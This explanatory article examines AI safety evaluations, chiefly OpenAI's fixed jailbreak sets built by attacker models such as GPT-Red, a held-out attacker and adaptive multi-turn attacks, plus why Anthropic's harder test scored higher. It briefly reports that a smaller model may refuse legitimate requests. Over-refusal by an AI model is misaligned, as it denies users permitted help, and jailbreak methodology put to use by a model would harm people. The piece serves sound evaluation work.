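The simulation predicted 8.6 harassing responses per 100,000 turns for Sol, compared with the April estimate of 56 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI changed the simulation so much between the two estimates that they aren't comparable, and it couldn't check whether the April forecast had been right. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own replies in the new simulation, the typical error was a factor of 1.2, which OpenAI attributes mostly to chance. OpenAI predicted that Sol would produce about as much forbidden content overall as GPT-5.5.

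### Astra and the jailbreaks written for older models

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the Production Benchmarks were becoming saturated too. According to a LessWrong commentary, *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, gore was the only category with much room left for improvement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a fixed set of jailbreaks on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models that were instructed to break earlier GPT models wrote the prompts. OpenAI trained one of these attackers, GPT-Red, to discover new attacks by practising against other models.

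These are the shares of attacks that each model resisted, in percent, without the other safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. The last column is a calculation from Astra's score, explained below:

| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Astra, lowest possible on the held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 94.6 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 96.4 |
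| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.4 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 96.6 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 83.0 |

OpenAI says that the older models' low scores are expected and don't represent their performance in real traffic. The LessWrong commentary makes the same point in saying Astra gets to "move last". The attackers had practised on its predecessors, and OpenAI could train Astra after learning what worked.

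Other results in the same card show how much the choice of prompts matters. On an ordinary test of severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time and Astra 99.8%. Astra's lead was 5.5 points, compared with 88 on the other test. In cybersecurity, Sol scored higher on a test using production chat conversations, 98.3% to Astra's 97.0%, although Astra was far ahead on the jailbreaks.

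OpenAI took half of the prompts in each category from a held-out attacker, one whose attacks it hadn't used to train Astra. Otherwise, Astra might have scored well just by recognising the styles of attack used in its training.

The card gives no separate score for the held-out half, but the overall score sets a lower limit on it. Astra failed on 1.8% of the severe biology prompts. Even if all those failures were in the held-out half, it failed on only 3.6% of that half and resisted 96.4%. The same calculation gives a less reassuring limit of 83.0% for cybersecurity, where Astra could have failed on about one in six unfamiliar attacks if it resisted every familiar one.

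Astra's results against the held-out attacker are good evidence that it didn't merely memorise its training attacks, at least in biology. How good depends on how different that attacker is from the others, which OpenAI doesn't describe. But the comparison with older models is still unfair, because the held-out attacker had also tried to break earlier GPT models and not Astra, so both halves of the set favour Astra. A fairer comparison would give an attacker the same number of tries against each model, or use prompts from an attacker that had practised on none of them.

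OpenAI has a test closer to this, in which attackers hold a conversation with the model and adjust their approach to its answers. A model gets credit only if it resists every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models here too, against attackers that OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training. The LessWrong commentary notes that Astra's worst-case score is still far from 100%, and expects a determined attacker to succeed against the model itself. The fixed set alone would give a much more comfortable impression. (Astra also beat Sol on Gray Swan's contest attacks, at 8.5% against 27.0% within 15 attempts.)

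OpenAI later added fixed-set results for two smaller models from Astra's generation, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which resisted 81.3% and 73.0% of the severe biology attacks. If the attackers had practised on neither, comparing Astra with these models is fairer than comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna scored higher than GPT-6 Sol on the cybersecurity attacks, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. The fixed set contains only attacks, so it can't show whether a model also refuses legitimate requests.

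### How a harder test can produce a higher score

Anthropic also added harder versions of its safety tests, beginning with Claude Opus 4.6. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly scored higher on the harder set (99.14%) than on the standard one (97.84%).

This can happen because difficulty depends on the model. A builder calls requests hard because earlier models handled them badly or because people expect them to be tricky. Developers then work on those weaknesses, and the next model may do better on them than on requests nobody worried about. Astra's results on jailbreaks written for its predecessors show how large this improvement can be.

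The two sets may also cover different subjects. Suppose a model fails on 15% of requests about one subject and 0.73% of all others. If that subject makes up a tenth of the standard set, the overall failure rate is about 2.16%. A harder set that leaves the subject out could have a failure rate of only 0.73%, even if its requests were no easier than the rest of the standard set.

Marking errors could have the same effect. If the standard set contains requests that a model may properly answer, like the translations in OpenAI's test, a more helpful model will lose points on it. Writers of a harder set may have checked each item more carefully. The difference of 1.3 points could also easily be chance if the sets are small. With 300 requests in each, its standard error would be about 1 point, but with 3,000 in each, the difference would be about four standard errors.

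Scores for earlier Claude models on the same versions of both sets would help distinguish between these explanations. If the earlier models did worse on the harder set, its requests were harder for them, and the reversal is specific to Mythos Preview. If they also did better on it, the set meant to be harder is probably easier, or the standard set contains more mistakes.
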